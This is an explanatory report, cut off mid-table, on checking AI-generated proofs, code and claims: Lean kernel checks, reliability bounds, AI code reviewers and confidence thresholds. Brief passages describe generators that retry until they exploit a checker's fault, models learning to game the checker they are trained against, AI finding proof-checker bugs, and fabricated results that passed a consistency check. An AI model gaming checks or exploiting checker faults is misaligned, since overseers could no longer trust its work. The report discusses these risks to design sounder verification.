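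Writing a formal proof used to take a great deal of human work. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to 500,000 lines. In 2026, according to Hales, Anthropic's AI produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Checking a proof takes far less work than writing one, but it can still require a powerful computer. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

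On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, which he had produced with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no human-readable paper (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No one had to read the 17 million lines, but people still had to examine three things.

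The first was the statement, because Lean checks a proof of exactly what someone has written, which may not be what they meant. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A natural way to write this in Lean omits "positive", which makes the statement false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless in one respect, since a false statement has no valid proof. Adding the condition that n is less than 3 would be worse, because no number would meet both conditions and Lean would accept a trivial proof of an empty claim.

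The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it before the proof existed. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was the same statement.

The second was the definitions the statement uses. A theorem about the zeta function proves nothing about prime numbers if the file defines "zeta function" wrongly. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that people read the relevant Mathlib definitions and confirmed that they express the classical hypothesis.

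The third thing to check was the assumptions. Lean lets a user add new axioms, which it accepts without proof, and its placeholder `sorry` lets an unfinished proof compile. Maier reports that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms and that a text search found no placeholders.

This reading was manageable because Mathlib already had the definitions. The classification of finite simple groups, for which the company Axiom announced a formal proof, is harder to check. By Buzzard's count on Xena, its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

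Proving facts about the definitions in a formal proof can make the reading easier. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) defines derivatives of polynomials by simple rules in another proof assistant, Isabelle. It then proves that these rules give the usual derivatives from calculus, so a reader doesn't have to take the definition on trust.

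A reader also needs to know which claim the formal proof covers. Buzzard looked at 290 results from OpenAI that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one case the paper announces a proof of a conjecture from 1960, but the code proves only a corollary from the paper.

Even when a formal proof establishes the same theorem as the written proof, its argument may be different. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. If the formal statement is right, this doesn't matter to someone who only needs the theorem, but the Lean check provides little assurance to someone who wants to build on the written argument.

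The kernel itself could still have a fault. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short burst of discoveries in 2026, when AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit such a bug unless asked to, but wanted stronger protection anyway. The Riemann proof therefore went through several checkers written by different programmers. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent. The checkers also worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, in case the original contained something malicious.

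### When the failure rates can be multiplied

A simple checker may have no faults at all, which is not a realistic hope for an AI reviewer. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that the possibility of a fault-free checker permits a calculation that would otherwise be wrong.

Their starting point was the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it is free of faults. Its target failure rate was at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies. The backup is much simpler and doesn't rely on software, so an assessor might reasonably believe, though not with certainty, that its design is perfect.

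The same reasoning applies to a generator and a checker. Let p_A be the chance that the generator gets a randomly chosen item wrong. Let p_B be the probability that the checker is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one wrong item it would accept. An error gets through only if the generator makes it and the checker accepts it, and a perfect checker never does. Therefore

P(an error gets through) ≤ P(the generator errs and the checker is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

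The multiplication is valid because whether the checker has a fault doesn't depend on the item. If the generator fails, the item is probably hard, but a hard item can't put a fault into a perfect checker. The result is an upper limit because the calculation treats an imperfect checker as missing every error, when it would still catch some.

If the generator is wrong on 1% of items and the checker has a 5% chance of being imperfect, the limit is

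0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005,

or 1 item in 2,000. This is an average over two very different situations. In 10,000 items, the generator makes about 100 errors. There is a 95% chance that the checker is perfect and stops them all, and a 5% chance that it is imperfect and lets through anything up to all 100. The average is at most 5, but a user shouldn't expect about 5 errors in each batch.

The argument fails for two ordinary fallible systems. Suppose the 5% is instead the share of all items that an AI reviewer would misjudge. Those items may include the hard ones that the generator gets wrong. In the worst case, the reviewer accepts every error, and 1% of items are still wrong after the check, 20 times the 0.05% that multiplying gives. Multiplying is correct if the 5% is the share of this generator's errors that the reviewer misses, but someone has to measure that share on those errors.

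Even with a checker that may be perfect, the two probabilities are only estimates, and the same doubt can affect both. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that everyone has understood the task, in which case p_A is 0.005 and p_B is 0.02. If there has been a misunderstanding, they are 0.055 and 0.32. The averages are still 0.01 and 0.05, but the average of the products is

0.9 × 0.005 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.055 × 0.32 ≈ 0.0019,

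almost four times as high as before. Littlewood and Rushby treat this as a separate step and derive a cautious limit that allows for it.

The independence also disappears if the generator can look for the checker's faults. An agent that retries until its work passes is more likely to submit a wrong item when the checker has a fault, because repeated attempts can find it. The limit also doesn't cover false alarms, so a checker that rejects everything is perfect by this definition because it never accepts an error.

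A wrong specification can undermine the calculation. Littlewood and Rushby assume that the properties the system must satisfy are the right ones, and they treat doubt about this as a separate uncertainty. If a proof checker has a one-in-a-million chance of a fault but the formal statement has a 5% chance of being mistranslated, the relevant p_B is about 5%. If the generator also wrote the statement, one misunderstanding can cause both the error and its acceptance, so the two are no longer independent.

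Dong's fabricated results show how much the two standards can differ. Number tracing made no mistakes in checking whether a report agreed with its files. But it was certainly imperfect as a check on whether the results were correct, so p_B was 1 and the limit was no lower than the generator's own error rate.

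## AI models as reviewers

Program checks leave many questions unanswered. Judging whether code does what the user wanted, for example, usually requires reading it, which an AI reviewer can do. Most of the evidence on how well AI reviewers perform comes from software, where companies run them on huge numbers of pull requests.

### How a review works

Suppose a bicycle-sharing scheme's software has a function, `trip_length`, that returns a trip's length in minutes. A pull request changes it to return seconds, and the function's own tests pass. But the billing code, in a file the pull request doesn't touch, still treats the result as minutes, so a 30-minute trip is billed as 1,800 minutes.

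To find this problem, a reviewer first needs the rest of the code, the specification and any rules the project has written down, because the changed lines alone (the diff) contain no sign of it. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a service that reviews pull requests, describes one way to supply those rules. A team puts them in a file called `REVIEW.md`, and every agent in the review receives its full text.

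The reviewer also needs tools to search the code, open other files and, ideally, run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the program can do no harm. Kaplan reports in *Building a better Bugbot* that Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, improved most when Cursor let the model call tools and choose where to look more closely. Cursor had to restrain the earlier version, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, from reporting too much. The new version was too cautious, so Cursor had to tell it to investigate every suspicious pattern.

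Next, the reviewer identifies a possible problem that is specific enough to test. Anthropic's service runs several agents in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. In the bicycle example, an agent might search for every use of `trip_length`, open the billing file and note that the code there may treat seconds as minutes.

The reviewer then tries to confirm the suspicion. It can trace the calculation by reading the code, or it can create a 30-minute trip and look at the charge. Finally, it decides what to report. Anthropic's service merges duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity, and a team can set its own standard of evidence. For example, a team can require agents to cite a file and line for any claim about what the code does, rather than infer the behaviour from a function's name. A review takes 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15 to $25.

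### Why a reproduced finding is worth more

When an AI reviewer supports a finding only with an argument, a person has to repeat the reasoning to check it, and a wrong argument can be as fluent as a right one. If the reviewer also provides an input that triggers the problem, the person can run it and see whether the problem occurs.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has tried both approaches. In its early experiments, models such as GPT-4 read risky code and reported possible security flaws, but they raised too many false alarms to be used at scale. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the system that replaced them. Each agent gets one file, an instruction that amounts to "there is a bug here, find it", and the means to build and run test cases. That instruction encourages false suspicions, but the agent has to demonstrate each bug, and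 the system dismisses any it can't reproduce. Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found this way, 180 of them rated high severity.

In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says there were fewer than 15 false alarms in total. Even counting only those 271 bugs as correct findings, precision is about 95%. That figure doesn't measure recall, and Mozilla doesn't think it has found every bug.

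In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the checker flagged 35 wrong claims and 95 correct ones, a precision of 27%. Suppose it reproduced 28 of the 35 real errors and, through faulty demonstrations, seemed to reproduce 2 of the 95 false alarms. The reproduced findings would then have a precision of 28/30, or 93%, and the other 100 would have a precision of 7%. Deleting those 100 would cut recall from 70% to 56%, so it is better to list them separately as argued but not reproduced.

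A problem that an agent can reproduce may not matter. Most of Mozilla's false alarms came from agents that had changed some condition to trigger the bug, such as turning on a setting meant only for testing. Grinstead also stresses that the system needs a clear definition of success. Memory errors have one because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects them as the program runs, so nobody has to specify the correct output.

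For most other errors, the reviewer has to write a test with an expected result, and that result may be wrong. Dong examined whether agreement between tests could expose such mistakes, counting a failed test only if most of the further tests that the model generated independently also failed on the same code. Even so, 12.2% of the remaining failures came from wrong tests, above the 2% limit Dong had set in advance. Some valid criticisms, such as that a design will be hard to maintain, can't be reproduced by running anything.

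Other companies now also test findings before reporting them. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes a more thorough review that independently reproduces every finding it reports. OpenAI's *Codex Security*, from March 2026, introduces a security reviewer that tries to confirm its findings in a sandbox where possible. Its false-positive rate fell by more than half during a trial, but OpenAI was also improving other parts of the system, so sandbox testing may not account for the whole drop.

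### When a comment is worth a person's time

OpenAI has worked on AI reviewers since at least 2024, when it presented a model called CriticGPT. Trained critics like it caught more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did, but they also reported some that didn't exist. CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which reviews every pull request inside OpenAI and is part of the company's coding agent, Codex.

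The successor's designers wanted it to make the comments with the highest value under this formula:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The next table explains the terms, using invented figures for the billing bug.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P(correct) | The probability that the finding is right | 0.6 |
| Cost saved | What the bug would cost if nobody caught it now | 120 minutes |
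| Cost of checking | The time a person needs to find out whether the comment is right, which they spend either way | 15 minutes |
| P(incorrect) | The probability that the finding is wrong | 0.4 |
| Cost of a false alarm | Any further damage from a wrong comment, such as a needless change or lost trust | 20 minutes |

The comment is worth

0.6 × 120 − 15 − 0.4 × 20 = 49 minutes,

so the reviewer should make it. With these costs, a comment is worth making whenever its chance of being right is above (15 + 20) / (120 + 20), or 25%. A comment about a spelling mistake in a private notebook may not be worth making even if it is certainly right, because reading it takes longer than the mistake will ever cost.

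Checking a reviewer's comment can take much longer than expected. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls dismissing comments on her own code and discovering, after an hour's work, that the reviewer was right. If checking takes 60 minutes instead of 15, the comment in the example is worth only 4 minutes, and the break-even probability rises to 57%. If a demonstration cuts checking to 3 minutes, the break-even probability falls to 16%. Reproducing a finding therefore makes it quicker to check as well as more likely to be right.

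The formula works only if the reviewer's probabilities are accurate. It favours precision when false alarms do a lot of harm, and Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall to get higher precision. They argue that developers will bypass a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, and it will then protect nobody. Each project can set its own balance by instructing the reviewer to report only the most certain and critical problems, as many findings as possible, or something in between.

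Better access improved both sides of this trade-off. When GPT-5 saw only the diff, it made many valuable comments but also raised many false alarms. With the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further. These comparisons rely on human ratings of comments about open-source code. Trębacz admits the ratings are imperfect, because even experienced engineers struggle to judge comments on code they don't maintain.

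In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that the reviewer still works on code from its own underlying model. It is a weak sign, because if the reviewer misses the same errors as the generator, it makes no comment on them and the percentage is unaffected. On bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer's recall was consistently higher for human-written code. Recall also fell faster on AI-written code when the reviewer had less computing time.

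The share of comments that lead to changes is an imperfect measure of precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment if the problem is minor or accept a wrong one if the change is harmless. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, goes too far by treating every unresolved comment as a false positive. Zhao's comparison of public repositories gives a similar figure for Codex, with authors addressing 45% of its comments, and ranks Cursor's own product first, at 78%.

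Trębacz and colleagues also argue that the checker used to train a generator should not be the one that people see. In training, no person reads the findings, and a false alarm does little harm. If checking takes no time and a false alarm does as much harm as losing one minute, the break-even probability in the example falls from 25% to below 1%, so the checker should report almost any problem it suspects. The training checker can also use extra information about the task to tell what the developer wanted, while a reviewer that works with people often has to guess, and has to earn their trust.

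A generator trained against the same checker could learn to score well with it by, for example, writing overly cautious code. This is another reason to keep a final check out of training.

### Useful comments and missed defects

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, reports that with its AI reviewer, the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. Findings that nobody marked could still be wrong, and neither figure measures how many bugs the reviewer missed.

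In independent benchmarks, AI reviewers whose comments are mostly useful still miss most of the known defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reviewers built on four models, plus Google's Gemini Code Assist, on 174 pull requests that had each introduced a bug someone later fixed. AI judges decided whether any comment identified the known bug and whether each comment was useful.

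The two best reviewers, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs overall, and 46% and 49% of the severe ones. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1% of all bugs, although the judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful. This can easily happen when a reviewer makes sound minor suggestions but misses the serious fault.

Asking each model to criticize and revise its own review raised both detection and usefulness for all four models. In an earlier version of the benchmark, *CR-Bench* (2026), this kind of self-criticism raised recall but added a lot of noise. The three judges agreed on which approach was better but not on how good it was, so comparing two reviewers under one judge is safer than relying on either score alone. GPT-5.2 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a third is not a limit on what AI reviewers can find.

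Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, evaluated AI reviewers with tests instead of AI judges. They turned 234 comments by human reviewers into tests that fail on the original code and pass once the problem is fixed. A coding agent then revised the code using only the AI reviewer's comments, and the tests showed whether the agent had fixed the problem the human had noticed.

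| Reviewer | Comments made | Tests passed after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 32.1% |
| Devin | 1,344 | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 20.1% |
| At least one of the four | | 41.5% |

Codex made about a quarter as many comments as Claude Code, as one would expect from a reviewer designed for precision. On the 42 tests that run the code and check its behaviour, both scored 38.1%.

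The other 192 tests inspect the text of the code, and some of them accept only the human reviewer's solution. In one case, the human and Claude Code both noticed a length limit on a text field. The human wanted to remove the limit and Claude Code suggested raising it, so the revised code failed the test. A low score can therefore mean that the AI reviewer had different concerns or preferred a different fix. When Zhang and colleagues read 92 of the AI comments, they judged 77 useful.

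### Extra readings, instructions and framing

Dong varied the review process to find out what determines how much an AI reviewer catches. The study used the short Python functions described earlier. The reviewer, usually GPT-5.6 Terra, read the 110 that had passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, and 150 that had passed both. It did not see the hidden tests, and it flagged a function if it rated any problem serious enough to block the code.

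The last column of the table is recall divided by the false-alarm rate. A flag multiplies the odds of a defect by this number.

| Review | Defective code flagged | Correct code flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 2.4 |
| Eight readings, any of which can flag | 30.0% | 16.0% | 1.9 |
| Eight readings with one added instruction | 60.9% | 36.7% | 1.7 |
| Twenty readings by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% | 1.3 |
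| Four readings by GPT-6 Astra | 32.7% | 10.7% | 3.1 |

Reading the same code eight times nearly tripled recall, because the model noticed different things each time. But each reading was also another chance to flag correct code. If the reviewer had read all 1,020 functions eight times, it would have flagged the 33 defective ones and about 146 correct ones, a precision of 18%. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points of recall, so Dong didn't find where further readings stop helping. Repetition helps only if the model's answers vary. One model, run at a setting that makes its answers nearly identical, gained only 3 points from seven further readings.

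The added instruction told the reviewer to look for what the visible tests don't cover. It doubled recall and more than doubled the false-alarm rate. With the instruction, the reviewer caught considerably more problems than twenty pooled readings from three models did at about the same false-alarm rate. The evidence that the extra flags led to better code is weaker. When the generator revised once in response to the findings, the instruction raised the share of functions that passed the hidden tests by 5.4 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +12.1.

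A reviewer may also flag defective code for the wrong reason. In one reading that Dong examined closely, the reviewer flagged 9 of the 110 defective functions but described the actual fault in only 5 to 7 of them.

Repeated readings can also raise precision if the system keeps only the findings that recur. An early version of Bugbot read each diff eight times, with the changes in a different order each time, and Kaplan reports that it discarded any bug that only one reading had found. Suppose the readings are independent, and each has a 10% chance of finding a particular bug and a 2% chance of raising a particular false alarm. After eight readings, the system would keep the bug about 19% of the time and the false alarm about 1% of the time.

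| Rule for eight readings | Finds the bug | Raises the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Report anything found at least once | 57% | 15% |
| Report only what at least two readings found | 19% | 1% |

The first rule suits a search for rare and serious errors, and the second suits a reviewer whose comments interrupt people. In practice, readings by one model aren't independent, so a mistake that the model repeats in every reading will pass the second rule.

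The definition of a flag can reverse the ranking of two reviewers. When Dong counted only blocking problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 4 of the 110 defective functions in eight readings, compared with GPT-5.6 Terra's 33. When any reported problem counted, Sonnet flagged 59.1% and Terra 34.5%, but Sonnet's false-alarm rate also rose, from 3.3% to 34.0%. Sonnet had reported problems in many of the defective functions but rated them minor.

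The reviewer's accuracy also depends on how the task is described. Dong's second set of code came from SciCode, a benchmark that divides scientific problems into steps, each with its own function. The reviewer read 81 defective functions and 150 correct ones, eight times each. When the task description covered the whole problem, it flagged 87.7% of the defective functions and 68.7% of the correct ones, sometimes objecting that one step didn't solve the whole problem. Dong then rewrote the description to name the single function as the task and present the rest as background. With the same code, the false-alarm rate fell to 36.0% and recall to 72.8%, which raised the ratio of recall to false-alarm rate from 1.3 to 2.0. A single reading under the new description had a recall of 61.7% and a false-alarm rate of 19.8%, a ratio of 3.1, so here too the extra readings found more defects but made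 each flag weaker evidence.

### What the missed defects were

Three models read the Python functions twenty times in total and never flagged 57 of the 110 defective ones. For 44 of those 57, two raters agreed that the specification didn't define what the function should do in the case that failed. For example, a function might have to return the middle item of a list, with no rule for lists with an even number of items. Only one of the two middle items would pass the hidden tests, but a reviewer who reads only the specification has no reason to call the other one wrong.

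Both raters were AI models, and one of them had run the study. The figure also depends on how the raters framed the question, since an earlier classification of the same 57 cases attributed most of them to inputs that the visible tests never tried. A third model, answering a slightly different question, judged the specification unsettled in 38 of the 57. An unsettled specification doesn't guarantee a miss, because many other functions with unsettled specifications were flagged by at least one model in at least one reading.

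If the raters are right, the remedy for many of these misses is a better specification rather than more reading. Dong tested this on 32 of the 44 functions by having a model add one rule to each specification. The reviewer had correctly diagnosed none of the 32 faults before the change, and it diagnosed 9 afterward. In all 9 cases, the new rule agreed with the hidden tests, but in most of the other 23 the model had guessed a rule that contradicted the tests. The 9 came from only five programming problems, too few to rule out chance. A person who knows what the function is for would presumably guess wrong less often.

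The kind of defect used to test a reviewer can affect its recall more than anything Dong changed about the review. When Dong planted defects in correct functions, the same reviewer flagged 90 of 92 in eight readings, or 98%, compared with 30.0% of the natural defects. It also flagged 11 of the 92 correct originals. The planted set had flaws that rule out a strict comparison, but someone who saw only the 98% would expect the reviewer to miss almost nothing. The 30.0% could lead someone to expect too little, because it leaves out every defect that the visible tests had already caught.

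A recall figure therefore can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate and a description of the defects in the test. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to try a reviewer on known defects before relying on it. The most informative defects are those from the team's own past work that its existing tests missed. Mixing in correct changes from the same period lets the trial measure false alarms as well.

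## Turning a checker's confidence into an error rate

A reader can't tell from a list of findings how far to trust the items that aren't on it. To judge that, the reader needs the checker to give every item a confidence score, and people to compare those scores with which items turned out to be right. Confidence here means the probability that an item is right, so 80% confidence means a 20% chance of error.

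### Calibration and ranking

When a checker's confidence scores are calibrated, items with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Scores that rank well are higher for correct items than for wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for flagging changes.

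A score can have either property without the other. Suppose three checkers score the same ten claims, eight right and two wrong.

| Checker | Confidence in the eight right claims | Confidence in the two wrong claims | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for all | 80% for both | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 99% for all | 95% for both | No | 1.00 |
| C | 100% for five, 60% for three | 60% for both | Yes | 0.81 |

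Checker A's scores correctly imply two errors in ten claims, but don't show which claims are wrong. Checker B gives the two wrong claims its two lowest scores, but its percentages imply about 0.2 errors instead of 2. For Checker C, there are 16 possible pairs of a right and a wrong claim. The right claim scores higher in 10 pairs and ties in 6. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 13/16.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. With enough labelled items (items someone has already judged right or wrong), a team can replace each score with the share of items at that score that were right. Checker B's 95% would become 0%. Nothing similar works for checker A. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) points out that moving a threshold or rescaling a score can't recover distinctions the score has lost.

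Real models can be very badly calibrated and still give estimates that help rank problems by how likely they are to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometry that it expected to resolve and estimate its chances on each. On the 87 valid ones, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only 9, or 10.3%. Its estimates still ranked the conjectures with an AUC of 0.71. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures with an estimate of at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the AUC is uncertain, but the overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance.

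With an AUC around 0.7, achieving a low error rate still means discarding many right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives typical AUCs of 0.70 to 0.85 for factual questions. In its simulation with an AUC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% requires discarding 52% of the right answers.

### Where the confidence comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. It graded them by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but five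 models did worse than random guessing, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite last at 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. A quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, so these scores don't carry over to ordinary work, but they show how much stated confidence varies between models.

A checker should state its confidence after examining an item. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found an AUC of 0.50 when the model gave its confidence before solving the problem and 0.79 when it did so afterwards.

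Stated percentages also tend to bunch at the top. *Beveridge* (2026) compares its own specialized models with five general ones. The general models each gave the same maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of their answers. A threshold has to accept or reject tied answers together. In each model's tied group, fewer than 95% of the answers were right, so no threshold could accept any answers and still meet a 95% accuracy target.

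Agreement among repeated samples can also serve as a confidence score. The model answers the same question several times, and the score is the share of answers that match. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared agreement with stated confidence on 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models. They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping items with similar scores. Stated confidence, once recalibrated, had the lower calibration error (0.033 against 0.068), but mainly because it stayed close to the average success rate, as checker A's does. Agreement was about twice as good at separating questions with different success rates and had a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

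The wording of the request also changed the stated scores. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a number, as a verbal label and as a choice between answering and passing. Correlations between the three ranged from −0.07 to 0.25, so two teams using the same model with different prompts could get quite different rankings.

To measure a model's uncertainty, repeated samples have to come from that model, and a mistake it makes every time will still show 100% agreement. Agreement among different models can also mislead, because they share many errors.

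The third source is a separate predictor, trained on items that people have already checked. It can be very simple. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used one for cancer records, where GPT-5-mini had to decide whether each change of treatment began a new line of therapy. Their method groups similar decisions and estimates the chance that a decision is wrong as

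(e + 4π) / (n + 4),

where clinicians have reviewed n decisions of that kind and overturned e, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians treat such cases. If π is 20% and clinicians have overturned 6 of 16 decisions, the estimate is (6 + 0.8)/20 = 34%. The starting estimate counts as four extra observations, so it matters less as reviews accumulate.

In simulations with 136 patients, this method had a calibration error of 0.058, compared with 0.278 for the model's stated confidence. The model had rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for 96% of its decisions. Its mistakes were concentrated in a few kinds of decision, such as those involving transplants, and this pattern was visible in the reviewers' past corrections but not in the stated scores.

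More elaborate predictors don't always do better. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that the predictor that was best at ranking answers was not the best calibrated. *Pinocchio* (2026), a predictor for models whose internals are not public, put 571 outputs in its most reliable group, and 27 of them (4.7%) were wrong. But people would have had to review 78% or 79% of the outputs to bring overall accuracy to 95%.

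### How much a clean sample proves

Whatever its source, a score says nothing definite about the error rate until somebody checks a random sample of items. Suppose a reviewer checks n items and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the items are independent, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1%, a sample of 100 items has a 37% chance of containing no errors, so a clean sample of that size is weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. To claim a rate below p with 95% confidence, the sample has to be large enough that a clean result would happen at most 5% of the time if the rate were p. The smallest rate that can be ruled out in this way is the upper bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for medical trials, gives it as

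1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For a bound of 1%, this means solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the reviewer needs 299 items without an error. A quick approximation for the upper bound is 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, which gives −np ≈ −3. Sixty items without an error give a bound of about 5%, and 300 give about 1%.

One error raises the requirement considerably.

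| Errors found | Items needed to claim under 5% | Items needed to claim under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

These figures assume that the reviewer fixes the sample size in advance. A reviewer who keeps adding items until the results look good will claim success too often. The figures also assume that the items are independent. If 299 claims come from three reports, one misread source could affect dozens of them, so the sample is weaker evidence than 299 independent claims would be.

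The reviewer must also be able to recognize an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a drug study reports none. If the reviewer misses half of all errors, finding none in 299 items supports an upper bound of only about 2% on the error rate.

### Choosing a threshold

The same bound can show how many items are safe to accept without reading them. The procedure has five steps.

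1. Choose a target, such as an error rate below 5% among accepted items, and a confidence level, such as 95%.
2. Draw a random sample of the work, called the calibration set, and have people label every item in it as right or wrong.
3. Sort the set by the checker's confidence, and fix a list of thresholds before looking at the labels.
4. Start with the strictest threshold. Count the errors among the items above it and calculate the upper bound on their error rate.
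5. Move to looser thresholds until the bound exceeds the target, then use the last threshold that passed.

In this invented example, the calibration set has 300 items and the target is 5%.

| Accept items with confidence of at least | Items accepted | Errors among them | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 95% | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 180 | 3 | 1.7% | 4.3% |
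| 80% | 240 | 8 | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Any | 300 | 21 | 7.0% | 9.9% |

The right threshold is 90%, which accepts 60% of the work. The observed error rate at 80% is also below the 5% target, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above it. The strictest threshold must accept at least 59 labelled items, because a smaller group couldn't rule out a true rate above 5% even if it contained no errors. For a 1% target, the minimum is 299, so a threshold that accepts 60% of the work would need about 500 labelled items in total.

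The fixed order matters because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If someone tries many thresholds and picks the most lenient one that passes, there are many chances for a bad threshold to pass by luck. With a fixed order, the procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the strictest bad one on the list passes first, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

Before today's language models, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) showed how to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate for image classifiers and similar systems. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) used the stopping rule above to do the same for AI judges that choose the better of two answers. Mistral-7B, a cheap model, judges first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the question passes to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If none of the three is confident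 enough, the system gives no verdict.

Jung and colleagues get the confidence score from a variant of repeated sampling. They show the judge a few past choices by one human annotator, ask it to predict that annotator's verdict, and repeat this with examples from other annotators. The score is the average probability across these simulated annotators. For GPT-4 on one dataset, using this score instead of stated confidence raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.72 and cut the calibration error from 0.215 to 0.095.

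They then compared ways of choosing the threshold, using 1,000 random calibration sets of 500 items each. The target was 90% agreement with people on summaries and 85% on chatbot answers.

| Method | Summaries: runs that met the target | Summaries: items accepted | Chat: runs that met the target | Chat: items accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that GPT-4's scores are calibrated | 42.0% | 89.6% | 0.1% | 95.2% |
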